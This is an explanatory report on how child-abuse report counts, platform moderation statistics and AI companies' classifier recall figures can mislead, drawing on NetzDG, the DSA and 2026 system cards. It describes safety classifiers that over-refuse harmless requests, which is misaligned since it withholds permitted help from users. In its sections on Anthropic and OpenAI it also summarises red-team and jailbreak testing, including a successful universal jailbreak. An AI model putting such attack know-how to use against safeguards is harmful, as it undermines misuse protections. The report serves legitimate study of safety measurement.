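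In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) disclosed that its staff had since reviewed the 2025 reports and confirmed 4,376 of them. Amazon retracted the other 99.6% as false positives.

Even the genuine reports were of little use to the police. NCMEC found that none of the 1.1 million was actionable, because Amazon had supplied no location or suspect, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Amazon said in its defence that it had warned NCMEC of this in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. The defence has some merit, since files collected from the public web don't come with user accounts, but they usually have web addresses, which NCMEC can use to ask hosts to remove the images. Amazon supplied those addresses, where it had them,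 only after its review. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only in January 2026.

Three counts of the reports NCMEC received about AI and child abuse in 2025 differ widely. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives 1.5 million with some connection to generative AI. Excluding Amazon's reports, it counts 182,000 in which offenders possessed, generated or tried to generate AI abuse material. But the committee's breakdown puts the number about users who generated or possessed such material at just over 7,000. Most of the 182,000 concerned people who used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file without typing a prompt.

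### Why companies report too much or too little

American law punishes a company that knowingly fails to report, but has no comparable fine for reporting too much. Suppose that failing to report a genuine case costs a company $10,000 on average in fines and bad publicity, while an automated report costs it 10 cents. The company saves money by reporting any file with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being genuine. Suppose also that each report takes $100 of an investigator's time, and that a genuine report is worth $10,000 to the public. Then the public benefits only from reports of files with about a 1 in 100 chance or better. The company doesn't pay the investigator, so it has no financial reason to stop there. Its number of reports rises, but the average report is less valuable and investigators have to look harder for the genuine ones.

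Amazon's conduct partly fits this account. Its spokesperson said it had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. Fear of fines probably wasn't the whole reason, because the fines apply only to knowingly failing to report, and Amazon had not checked whether a given match was genuine. A loose threshold also makes sense for cleaning training data, since wrongly discarding a harmless picture matters little. Amazon then reported everything the filter removed, although the police needed a much stricter threshold.

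Political pressure also encourages high counts. Axios' *Blackburn presses Big Tech on REPORT Act compliance* (2025) describes Senator Marsha Blackburn's demand that Microsoft, Google, Discord and X explain why they were filing fewer reports. She may have had good reason, since NCMEC believed that some platforms were neglecting their duty. But in 2024 NCMEC had begun to let large platforms bundle reports about the same viral image into one. Meta (2026) attributes much of the fall in its own count that year to this change. Nobody could tell from totals alone whether a company had combined duplicate reports or stopped looking for abusive material.

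NCMEC complained to Grassley that many companies "tout the number of reports they submit" without disclosing that millions lack basic information. Meta, which files the most, fairly described surveillance bias when it told him that its total reflects its investment in detection and doesn't mean that abuse is worse on its apps. However, Meta's 2025 reports also included many duplicates, which the company attributes to expanded scanning on Instagram.

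Over-reporting eventually brought Amazon bad publicity, and after months of it the company began having people confirm matches from the public web before reporting them. By then it had been filing unchecked reports for more than a year, and the publicity came only because journalists and a Senate committee asked what the reports contained.

A company has more reason to hold back on police referrals. A mistaken referral can send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel, and the company may face a privacy complaint and hostile news coverage. Even a referral that leads to an arrest can draw criticism. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. A missed referral usually has no consequences for the company, because outsiders never learn that the conversation took place.

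Tumbler Ridge showed that a missed referral can seriously harm a company. OpenAI now has a strong reason to refer borderline cases, so a rise in its referrals in 2027 might reflect fear of another such case more than any change in its users.

Companies can also under-report child abuse without breaking the law, because the statute requires them to report what they become aware of but not to search for it. A chatbot company that feared headlines linking its product to child abuse could lower its count by scanning less. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's high count made its AI products look unusually prone to generating abuse images, when the reports came from an effort to keep such images out of its models. Of the more than 2,000 companies registered to file reports, just over 300 did so in 2025. Some of the others presumably had nothing to report, but the totals don't show how many had searched.

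### Fields that would make the counts readable

NCMEC already measures the share of a company's reports that contain usable information. In 2025, only 4% of reports from the dating app Grindr included any location. NCMEC also names the companies for which more than half of reports lacked enough information to identify a jurisdiction. The list includes xAI and Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, but not OpenAI. A company could improve its share by giving the location of the server the user connected through, even if the user was in another country. It could also withhold reports that lack a location, including those that show a child whom police have never identified.

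The share of reports that police acted on would come closer to what readers want to know. OpenAI makes few enough police referrals that it could ask police what came of each one. But if a police visit persuades someone to abandon a plan, there may be no charge, and a successful referral will look like a false alarm. A company could also raise its share by referring only people who make blatant threats, which would exclude cases like Tumbler Ridge.

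The share of reports to NCMEC that are acted on also depends on people outside the company. Meta says that a coding error at NCMEC sent low-priority reports directly to investigators, and that fixing it cut the reports investigators received about matters other than abuse images by about 45%. Police also give feedback on only some reports. They judged over 80% of the Snapchat reports they commented on to be unusable, but the share may be different for the rest.

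Time to report matters most when someone is in immediate danger, but the company would choose when to start measuring. If it started when a reviewer confirmed the case, it could claim to report within an hour even if the conversation had waited three weeks for review. A speed target would also reward companies for skipping review, and Amazon's automated reports could have scored very well on it.

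Companies could also state how many distinct users and files their reports cover, and how many reports they later supplemented or retracted. These figures would have exposed much of the duplication in OpenAI's series and the errors in Amazon's. For police referrals, companies could state how many escalated cases they declined to refer. This would show how selective they were, though a company could keep the number low by escalating fewer cases.

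The number of usable reports (total reports multiplied by the usable share) is harder to manipulate than either figure alone. Filing empty reports doesn't raise it, and withholding weak but usable ones lowers it. It would still rise with the number of users, and someone other than the company would have to decide what counts as usable.

Publishing such figures seems to change what companies do. Grassley released NCMEC's findings about eight companies in April 2026, and by August NCMEC was reporting that all eight had significantly improved, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. The committee had an interest in claiming credit, and NCMEC had already noticed better reports from Amazon, Grindr and xAI in the first months of the year. But some of the changes are concrete; for example, Grindr resubmitted about 7,000 reports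 with better location data and promised to resubmit another 54,000.

Some of these fixes will distort the next totals. Discord now combines its reports into 12-hour batches, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire*, so its count may fall even if it finds just as much abuse. Grindr's count could rise by up to 61,000 if NCMEC counts resubmitted reports as new.

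## Content moderation reports by online platforms

Online platforms have had legal duties to report on their safety longer than AI companies have. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which took full effect in January 2018, covered social networks with more than two million users in the country. These networks had to delete manifestly illegal posts, such as incitement to hatred, within 24 hours of a user's complaint. Any network that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months, stating how many complaints it had received and how many had led it to delete or block content.

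### Facebook's 886 complaints

*Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Heldt, 2019) compares the complaint counts for 2018. *Germany* (Library of Congress, 2019) gives the number of posts each company deleted in the first half of 2018.

| | Complaints, January to June | Complaints, July to December | Posts deleted, January to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 264,818 | 256,462 | about 29,000 |
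| YouTube | 214,827 | 250,957 | about 58,000 |
| Facebook | 886 | 500 | 362 |

Facebook had the most users of the three platforms but received about one complaint for every 300 that Twitter did. Anyone who took the counts at face value would have concluded that Facebook had almost no illegal content in Germany.

The gap came mainly from where each company put its complaint form. On Twitter and YouTube, a user who flagged a post could tick a box to complain under the act. On Facebook, the button next to a post offered only categories from the company's own rules, including hate speech. To complain under the act, the user had to find a separate form through the Help Center or a link beside the company's legal notice. The form carried a warning that a false statement could be punishable by law, although Heldt points out that this rule doesn't apply to statements made to private parties.

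None of this proves that Facebook intended to lower its count. It had assigned about 65 people to complaints under the act, or one for every 14 complaints in the first six months, which suggests that it had expected many more. It also had an ordinary reason to steer users towards its own rules, because it could delete a post worldwide if the post broke those rules, but would block it only in Germany if it broke only German law. Facebook (2018) described the separate form in its first report and counted the complaints that came through it, so the number was true and correctly labelled.

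Facebook's 886 complaints concerned 1,704 posts, because one complaint could list several. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *German Companies Report on the Implementation of New Hate Speech Law* mistakenly gives 1,704 as the number of requests Facebook received and compares it with Twitter's 265,000 complaints. The error hardly affects a comparison between numbers this far apart, but it could reverse a trend. In the second half of 2018, Facebook received 500 complaints about 1,048 posts. A reader who compared the earlier 886 complaints with these 1,048 posts would see an 18% rise, when complaints had fallen by 44% and posts by 38%.

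In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million, out of a possible €50 million. It found Facebook's form for reporting illegal posts "too hidden" and concluded that most users who wanted to report such posts had used the ordinary reporting button instead. Facebook's report left those complaints out, so it was incomplete, and the public could not judge from it how well the complaint system worked. The office ruled that a network with several reporting channels must make them clear to users and count the complaints from all of them. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it also faulted Facebook for describing its internal organisation poorly and for not showing whether it gave complainants the reasons for its decisions.

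Facebook disputed the finding, said the law was unclear and announced an appeal. VOA reported that it meant to drop the appeal once it had settled the matter with the authorities. The case was still pending in October 2021, according to Peukert's *Das Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz* (2022). By mid-2020 the office had opened 1,462 proceedings under the act, and only this one had ended in a fine. The number of posts in Facebook's reports rose from 1,050 in the first half of 2019 to 4,274 in the second, perhaps because of the fine, but was still tiny compared with the other two companies' numbers. The separate form was still in use when Meta published its *NetzDG Transparency Report* (2023).

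The office's rule on counting complaints from every channel is sensible but hard to apply. A user who clicks "hate speech" on a Facebook menu may mean that the post is criminal, breaks Facebook's rules, or is merely vile. If Facebook had counted every such click, its total could have exceeded Twitter's by as much as it fell short. Peukert notes that legal scholars disagreed about whether a complaint under a company's own rules was also a complaint under the act.

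The 100-complaint threshold gave networks another incentive to hide the form. Instagram, which Facebook also owned, did not have to report in the first year because it had received too few complaints. A network whose form was hard enough to find could avoid reporting, and the public would not even see a suspiciously low number.

The German government arguably had better evidence before it passed the act. Its bill cited a monitoring exercise in which YouTube had deleted 90% of reported criminal posts, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. The monitors had judged the posts criminal before reporting them, so the percentages measured how well each company responded. Under the act, ordinary users chose what to report. In the first half of 2018, YouTube deleted about 27% of what they reported and Twitter 11%, but outsiders could not tell from the companies' reports whether the rest was legal or had wrongly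 been left up.

### The proactive rate

Besides complaint counts, which depend on users, platforms publish a proactive rate, which is the share of the content they removed that they had found before any user reported it. Facebook reported a proactive rate of about 97% for hate speech in 2021. That is a share of the hate speech Facebook removed, but it is easily misread as a share of all hate speech on the platform.

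Suppose users publish 100,000 harmful posts on a platform. The platform removes 5,000 of them, including 4,850 that it found before anyone complained. Its proactive rate is 4,850 divided by 5,000, or 97%. Its recall is 5,000 divided by 100,000, or 5%. The proactive rate can be high despite the low recall because it doesn't count the 95,000 harmful posts that stay up.

In October 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had disclosed. Facebook staff had estimated that the company acted on as little as 3–5% of hate speech, measured by views, and about 0.6% of content that broke its rules on violence and incitement. Facebook replied that these estimates covered only removals, and that it also protected users by showing suspect posts to fewer people. This is a fair objection to treating 5% as a measure of Facebook's whole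 effort, but it doesn't support the 97% figure, which also leaves out posts that Facebook showed to fewer people but didn't remove.

The proactive rate can also move in the opposite direction from safety. In each row below, users publish the same 100,000 harmful posts.

| | Removed, platform found first | Removed after a user's report | Proactive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4,850 | 150 | 97% | 5% |
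| Platform ignores most user reports | 4,850 | 50 | 99% | 4.9% |
| Platform acts on many more user reports | 4,850 | 5,150 | 48.5% | 10% |
| Software also removes 5,000 harmless posts | 9,850 | 150 | 98.5% | 5% |

Hiring more people to answer complaints could double a platform's recall while halving its proactive rate. Hiding the complaint button would raise the proactive rate, because fewer removals would begin with a user's complaint.

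The rate is more useful alongside the number of removals. In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook removed about 1.6 million pieces of hate speech, 24% of which it had found before users reported them. In the second quarter of 2021, it removed about 31.5 million and had found almost 98% of them before users did. The number it found itself therefore rose from roughly 0.4 million to 31 million, while removals that began with a user's report fell from about 1.2 million to under 0.8 million. Facebook's software was finding far more hate speech than before, but its staff estimated that the company was still acting on only a few percent of the hate speech on the platform.

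### Prevalence sampling

To learn how much harmful content remains, a company has to look at content that nobody has flagged. Meta and YouTube do this by randomly sampling views from everything users watched or scrolled past. Reviewers check the content behind each view against the company's rules, and the company reports the share of views that went to rule-breaking content. A post's chance of being sampled is therefore proportional to the number of views it gets.

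Meta calls the result prevalence. It estimates that the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook fell by about half between mid-2020 and mid-2021, to 0.05%, or 5 views in every 10,000. YouTube's version is the violative view rate, which covers all its rules for videos rather than one type of harm. When YouTube introduced this measure in April 2021, it estimated the rate at 0.16–0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, down from 0.63–0.72% three years earlier. The Facebook and YouTube figures don't show which platform was more harmful, because they measure violations of different rules.

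Unlike complaint counts, a prevalence estimate based on sampling doesn't depend on users' willingness to complain and doesn't rise when detection improves. The main difficulty is that violations are rare. In a random sample of 100,000 views with a true prevalence of 0.05%, reviewers would expect to find about 50 violations, but chance alone could easily make that 36 or 64.

A company can reduce the work by oversampling views of content that its classifier considers suspicious and then weighting the results. Suppose the suspicious group makes up 1% of all views. Reviewers check 10,000 views from that group and find 300 violations, or 3%. They check another 10,000 from the remaining 99% of views and find two, or 0.02%. The estimate is

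0.01 × 3% + 0.99 × 0.02% = 0.0498%.

Two posts account for about 40% of that estimate. If a reviewer had judged one of them acceptable, the estimate would have been 0.04% instead of 0.05%, and the company could have announced a 20% improvement. Readers therefore need the margin of error and the sampling method as well as the estimate.

Prevalence can also fall because users see more harmless content. If 5 million of 10 billion views are of hateful posts, prevalence is 0.05%. If the platform then adds a feed of short cooking videos that doubles total views, prevalence drops to 0.025%, although people still see hateful posts 5 million times. Measuring by views also gives little weight to some serious harms. A post that reveals a woman's address to 40 violent men adds only 40 views to the total.

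The company also decides what counts as a violation. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and began to permit some previously banned insults about groups. If reviewers apply the new rules, posts that would have counted as violations in 2024 no longer do, and prevalence falls without any change in what users see. A company could avoid this by having reviewers label a small part of each new sample under the old rules for a year or two.

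An audit can confirm that a platform calculated its metrics correctly without showing that it defined them well. Meta hired the accounting firm EY to examine the figures in its enforcement report for the last quarter of 2021, and EY concluded that Meta had stated them fairly. However, EY judged the figures against criteria that Meta had set, so its work gave readers good reason to believe that Meta had followed its own method but much less reason to think that the method measured what they cared about.

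### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act displaced most of the German law. The German law stopped applying to YouTube on 25 August 2023, according to Google's *Removals under the Network Enforcement Law*. *Zur gesetzlichen Regulierung sozialer Medien* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026) explains that most of its remaining provisions stopped applying on 17 February 2024. The EU law requires more kinds of figures, including error rates for automated moderation, and adds two ways to check them.

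Whenever an online platform restricts something a user has posted, it generally has to tell the user why, and it must send that statement of reasons, without personal data, to the European Commission's public Transparency Database. Each entry records the type of restriction, whether the platform relied on the law or on its own rules, and whether software detected the content or made the decision. Outsiders can add up the entries and compare them with the totals in the platform's own reports.

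Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared the database's entries with the platforms' own reports in a study published in 2025. They analysed all 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, in late 2023. Many entries were inconsistent with one another or with the platforms' reports, and X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. For example, X declared no automated decisions in its entries but described automated moderation in its report.

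The data can't establish that X hid its use of automation. Burnat and Davidson (2026), who model how a company might game repeated audits in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, note that the study does not identify strategic intent. An engineer who filled a required field with a default value would have produced the same entries. Trujillo and colleagues also found that the database's structure did not fully suit what the platforms had to report. For example, a platform that suspends an account with 400 posts might record one decision in the database and 401 in its report, and both counts could be defensible.

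The inconsistencies are still useful because they give a regulator something specific to ask about. Under the German act, the public had only one official count from each company and could compare it only with its rivals' counts.

However, the database contains only decisions to act. When a platform leaves a harmful post up, it creates no entry, so nobody can calculate recall from the database, however accurate the entries are. Nearly all the entries also cite the platform's own rules, rather than the law, as the ground for the decision. Peukert had found the same tendency under the German act, where Facebook worked almost entirely from its own standards, and YouTube and Twitter checked complaints against theirs first. Neither regime shows how much illegal content a platform removed, because a company that deletes a criminal threat under its own rule against threats need not decide whether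 it was criminal.

### Audits and enforcement

The other check is a yearly independent audit, which the largest platforms and search engines must pay for. The auditor examines each of the company's obligations under the act, including its transparency reports, and gives an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The first audit reports came out in late 2024, and several platforms, including X, received a negative opinion.

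Under the Commission's audit rules, a negative conclusion on a single obligation makes the overall audit opinion negative. A platform that failed one obligation out of several dozen gets the same overall result as one that failed twenty, so readers can learn little about which platforms are worst by counting negative opinions. Auditors also declined to reach conclusions on some obligations because the Commission was already investigating them, which left some of the most disputed conduct unassessed.

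An auditor can check whether a company's records support its moderation totals and whether the company followed its stated method. These checks would probably have caught some of the discrepancies in the database. But the act doesn't require platforms to report prevalence or recall by any common definition, so an auditor may have no such figures to check.

In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, for the misleading design of its blue check marks, the poor state of its advertising archive and its failure to give researchers access to public data. None of these violations concerned the accuracy of moderation counts, but data access matters for those counts because researchers who can collect posts themselves can estimate how much harmful content a platform leaves up.

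Two months earlier, the Commission had announced preliminary findings against Meta that resembled the German case. It considered that Facebook and Instagram made reporting illegal content needlessly difficult, with extra steps and a confusing design that could discourage users from finishing a report. Meta denied breaking the law.

### What the standard templates changed

Until 2025, each company chose the layout of its reports under the act and, in part, the categories. One company could report by country and another by type of harm, and their reports could cover different months. Companies could also publish the data in PDF files, which researchers had to copy by hand. The Commission then imposed a standard template. Companies had to collect data in the new form from July 2025, and the first reports using it were due in early 2026. Reports now cover the same periods, use the same categories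 and are machine-readable.

The template makes it harder for a company to switch to a more flattering reporting period or merge a category with poor results into a better one, and it lets a researcher compare dozens of platforms in an afternoon. Because each column has a set meaning, the template would also have made Facebook's 886 complaints harder to confuse with its 1,704 posts.

The template for content moderation reports doesn't standardise how hard a company looks for harm or what its own rules forbid. Two platforms can each enter 10,000 hate speech removals in the same cell, even if one bans slurs and the other bans only threats. The template also has no cell for harmful posts that stayed up, so a platform that cut its moderation staff by half could fill it in correctly and report fewer removals.

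The template also preserves the distinction that kept Facebook's German count low. Platforms must state how many notices of illegal content they received through the channel that the act requires, but they need not count ordinary flags under their own rules as notices. Like the German act, the act requires this channel to be easy to access and use. If a platform makes it tedious, more users will choose the ordinary flag or give up, and the platform will report a low number of notices while still following the template.

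## Classifier recall in AI companies' system cards

The EU's template has no cell for harmful posts that a platform missed. AI companies sometimes publish a figure for misses in their system cards, where they describe the classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

According to Pao and colleagues, companies can use a system card as the transparency report that SB 53 requires with each new model, and New York will allow the same from January 2027. A recall figure that a company chose to include therefore looks more official than it did when the cards were voluntary, although no one outside the company has to check it.

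The legal status also gives companies a reason to be vague. In the lawsuit over the Cruise crash, the court rejected claims about the phrase "fully driverless" but allowed claims about "Level 4" autonomy, an engineering term with a published definition. Pao and colleagues, who are lawyers, conclude that companies are safer using plain, nontechnical language in public statements. A company that followed this advice would call its classifier "effective", which is hard to disprove, and leave out its recall.

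### How Anthropic tests its classifiers

Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) shows how a company produces such a figure. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of request. It used a language model to generate many example conversations from the list, some of which imitated known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). Anthropic then trained one classifier to screen users' prompts and another to screen the model's answers as it writes them.

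Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The model and classifiers together therefore stopped 95.6% of the attacks. The model alone stopped 14%, so the classifiers stopped about 8,160 of the 8,600 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, or 95%.

Those two percentages are almost equal here, but they can differ widely when the model is better at refusing. Suppose a newer model refuses 90% of attacks on its own, and the whole system stops 95%. The classifiers then caught only half of the attacks that got past the model. A company could report the 95%, and a reader could easily mistake it for the classifiers' recall.

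Language models generated both the training examples and the test prompts, so both may omit the same kinds of attack. Anthropic therefore also invited people to attack the system. In the first round, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all the forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a more usable version to the public for about a week. Four of 339 participants passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

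Anthropic's successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes a system that uses less compute. It screens every exchange quickly and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. It refused only 0.05% of real traffic. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on roughly 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. This does not imply a recall of 99.9995%, because many of the attempts were probably failed drafts that would not have got a harmful answer from an unprotected model either, and an attacker who finds one working method can use it repeatedly.

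### What companies reported in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) contains several figures that look like recall. The table shows the share of harmful biology requests that GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, handled safely in three tests.

| Test | Source of the requests | What faced them | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of jailbreaks, "high risk" category | Attacker models told to defeat earlier GPT models | Model alone | 5.8% | 97.3% |
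| Refusal test, "severe" category | Synthetic, red-team and real prompts chosen by OpenAI | Model alone | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| BioTIER | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Model with safeguards | 66.2% | 82.9% |

Astra improved on Sol by about 92 percentage points in the first test, 6 in the second and 17 in the third. OpenAI warns that the older models' low scores on the jailbreaks don't represent their performance on real traffic, because the attacks were designed to defeat those models. It also gives a 95% range for each jailbreak score, such as 95.6–98.7% for Astra's 97.3%. These ranges account for chance in a test of limited size, but not for the possibility that real attackers use different methods.

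The first two tests measure the model's own refusals. OpenAI separately tests its misuse monitor, which has two stages. Fast classifiers pick out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether to block the response. OpenAI reports the combined performance of the two stages, which matters because if each caught 90% of the harmful cases that reached it, together they would catch only 81%.

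OpenAI's test set for the monitor combines borderline or plausibly risky cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators want the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples. Difficult cases are useful for finding weaknesses, but performance on them doesn't show how well the monitor works on ordinary traffic. OpenAI describes what the monitor should block, such as responses that help ordinary users troubleshoot a respiratory virus experiment.

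Anthropic's best-known recent recall figure covers a single jailbreak technique that the company already knew about. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). When the model returned, it had a new classifier that blocked the technique behind the order "in over 99% of cases", as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The figure was the right one for showing that Anthropic had dealt with that technique, but it can't be used to estimate how many attacks of other kinds would succeed.

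The summary of Anthropic's original Fable 5 system card describes the cybersecurity classifiers in words, as "effective at detecting cyber use". Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as an earlier Fable model, so a reader would need the earlier model's classifier recall to judge those safeguards.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states that the company's model cards are meant to cover "mitigation approaches, and safety performance". According to a summary by ConductAtlas, Google tested this model further for cyberattack skills because its predecessor had reached an "alert threshold", and kept protections active for both cyber and weapons risks. An alert threshold is a level of dangerous ability in the model, not the score at which a classifier blocks a message. Readers also can't tell what share of attacks the protections stop from the statement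 that they are active.

### Estimating what a classifier missed

Staff normally review only the messages a classifier flags, so a company also has to sample unflagged messages to estimate the classifier's recall in real use.

Suppose users send 1,000,000 messages. The classifier flags 5,000, and reviewers find that 4,000 of these are harmful, so its precision is 80%. The company then has reviewers read a random sample of 2,000 of the 995,000 unflagged messages, and they find four harmful ones, or 0.2%. The estimates are

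missed messages = 0.2% × 995,000 = 1,990

recall = 4,000 ÷ (4,000 + 1,990) = about 67%.

The recall estimate is very uncertain because it depends on four messages. The 95% range for the number of missed messages is about 540 to 5,100, which corresponds to recall between 88% and 44%. If the reviewers had found five harmful messages instead of four, the recall estimate would have dropped from 67% to 62%. If they had read 20,000 messages and found 40 harmful ones, the estimate would still be 67%, but the range would narrow to 60–74%.

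The same company might report a recall of 97% on its own test set. Both figures could be correct, since the 97% applies to the test examples and the 67% to what users sent. A regulator who wanted to know how many dangerous messages got through would need the 67% figure, even with its wide range.

Requests for help with weapons are much rarer than the harmful messages in this example, which makes random sampling almost useless for estimating recall. Suppose the classifier catches 40 genuine requests in a million messages, and reviewers find none in a sample of 2,000 unflagged messages. With 95% confidence, the rate of such requests among unflagged messages is below about 0.15%. That allows for up to about 1,500 missed requests, so recall could be anywhere from under 3% to 100%.

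Oversampling suspicious messages helps, as it does when platforms estimate prevalence, but it won't find harmful messages disguised so well that the classifier rates them as entirely innocent. Reviewers may also fail to recognise a harmful message. OpenAI notes that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions and accounts, so no single message in the sample would look dangerous.

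Companies have good reason to test weapons classifiers on prepared examples, but they can't be sure those examples resemble real attacks without knowing about the attacks they missed.

### Choices that raise reported recall

The simplest way to report a higher recall is to test on easy or old examples. GPT-5.6 Sol safely handled 94.3% of the severe biology prompts in OpenAI's refusal test, but refused only 5.8% of the high-risk jailbreaks that attacker models had written to defeat models of its generation. A company that published only the first result would seem to have almost solved the problem. OpenAI used a fixed set of jailbreaks for the second test, so Astra's 97.3% will also become outdated as attackers develop new methods. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model it had not used to produce training data, to make the test less dependent on attacks the model had trained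 against.

A company can also build its test set from cases the classifier has already caught, perhaps without noticing. In the example above, the 4,000 confirmed harmful messages on file would be a convenient test set, but the classifier would score about 100% because it flagged every one. The proactive rate that platforms publish has a similar flaw, since it leaves out harmful content that nobody found. Adding cases from user reports, outside testers and police inquiries would make the test more representative and would usually lower the score.

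An average can hide a weak category. If a classifier catches 99% of 900 requests about common malware and 40% of 100 requests about attacks on power stations, its overall recall is 93%. The company could raise that to 96% without improving the classifier, by adding another 1,000 malware requests to the test. Giving each category equal weight prevents this, but doesn't reveal the weak category. OpenAI averages its cybersecurity safety scores across eight sources of test conversations. If a model scored 0.99 on seven of them and 0.60 on the eighth, the average would still be 0.94.

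The result also depends on how responses are graded. SecureBio's 82.9% includes "soft" refusals, in which the model replies but a panel of AI models judges that it has not really answered. Counting only outright blocks would produce a lower figure. SecureBio also noted in its assessment of Sol that the answers a model gives can vary considerably in risk, so two systems that each miss 17% of requests may not be equally dangerous.

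Lowering a classifier's threshold raises recall but also produces more false positives. In SecureBio's test, Astra's safeguards refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. Some of the increase in recall from 66.2% to 82.9% may therefore have come from refusing more requests overall rather than from better detection of dangerous ones. OpenAI published both rates, so readers can see the trade-off. Anthropic made a similar trade-off. It acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that its new cyber classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

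In August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring riskier work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The 85% figure doesn't show whether recall stayed the same or fell sharply. If 100 of every 1,000 blocks had been of truly dangerous requests, the 150 blocks that remained could include all 100 of them or far fewer.

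Finally, a test may allow each attacker only one attempt, but real attackers can try again. If a classifier stops 95% of attempts and attempts are independent, 64% of attackers who try 20 times will get through at least once. If it stops 99%, 18% will. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker who repeats a bad idea will keep failing, and one who learns from refusals will succeed more often than these figures.

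OpenAI deals with this in a separate jailbreak test, in which attacker models adjust their approach over several messages. If the attackers get ten attempts, for example, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Even this standard can be too strict or too lenient. OpenAI argues that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need tailored help at many steps, so a single leaked answer might not be enough, and repeated attempts give the company more chances to notice and ban the account. In a cyberattack, however, one working piece of code could do serious damage.

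### Missing disclosures

A company can also leave information out altogether. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in four categories (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assigning it a risk tier from one to three in each. OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

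OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulations. OpenAI had assessed the models under the older framework and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

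The text of the law seems to strongly support the complaint. SB 53 requires a developer to publish summaries of the risk assessments it conducts under its framework, and of their results. OpenAI could argue that it promised only to assign tiers, not to publish them, but if it assigned tiers privately, it arguably should have summarised them, and if it assigned none, it didn't follow its framework. However, the Astra card has long sections on whether the model obeys instructions and how OpenAI monitors it. These sections give readers considerable evidence about loss of control, though no rating, and a court might decide that they were an adequate summary.

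The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about the model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI conceded that its Preparedness Framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the framework required the disputed safeguards only for models that combined high cyber ability with the ability to work independently for long periods.

Both disputes arose because OpenAI had made a fairly specific promise. A developer that promised only to assess risks "appropriately" would be much harder to accuse of breaking its word. In Model Republic, the Midas Project argues that companies therefore write the standards by which others judge them. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". None of the state laws requires a framework to include a commitment to publish recall, so a company that leaves it out can't be accused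 of breaking that commitment.

In an earlier case of missing disclosure, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to publish its models' capabilities and limitations. Fortune (2025) reported that the company said on 2 April a card was "forthcoming" but had still not published one a week later. SB 53 would now forbid such a delay, because it requires developers to publish the transparency report no later than the model's release.

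Readers also need to be able to see later changes. Google DeepMind's list of its cards, *Model cards*, dates Gemini 2.5 Pro's card "Updated 27 June 2025", so someone reading the list today wouldn't learn that the card was late. The dated change log at the top of OpenAI's Astra card includes a correction to health scores affected by a faulty test setup. With a log like that, a company can't quietly replace a poor recall figure with a better one.

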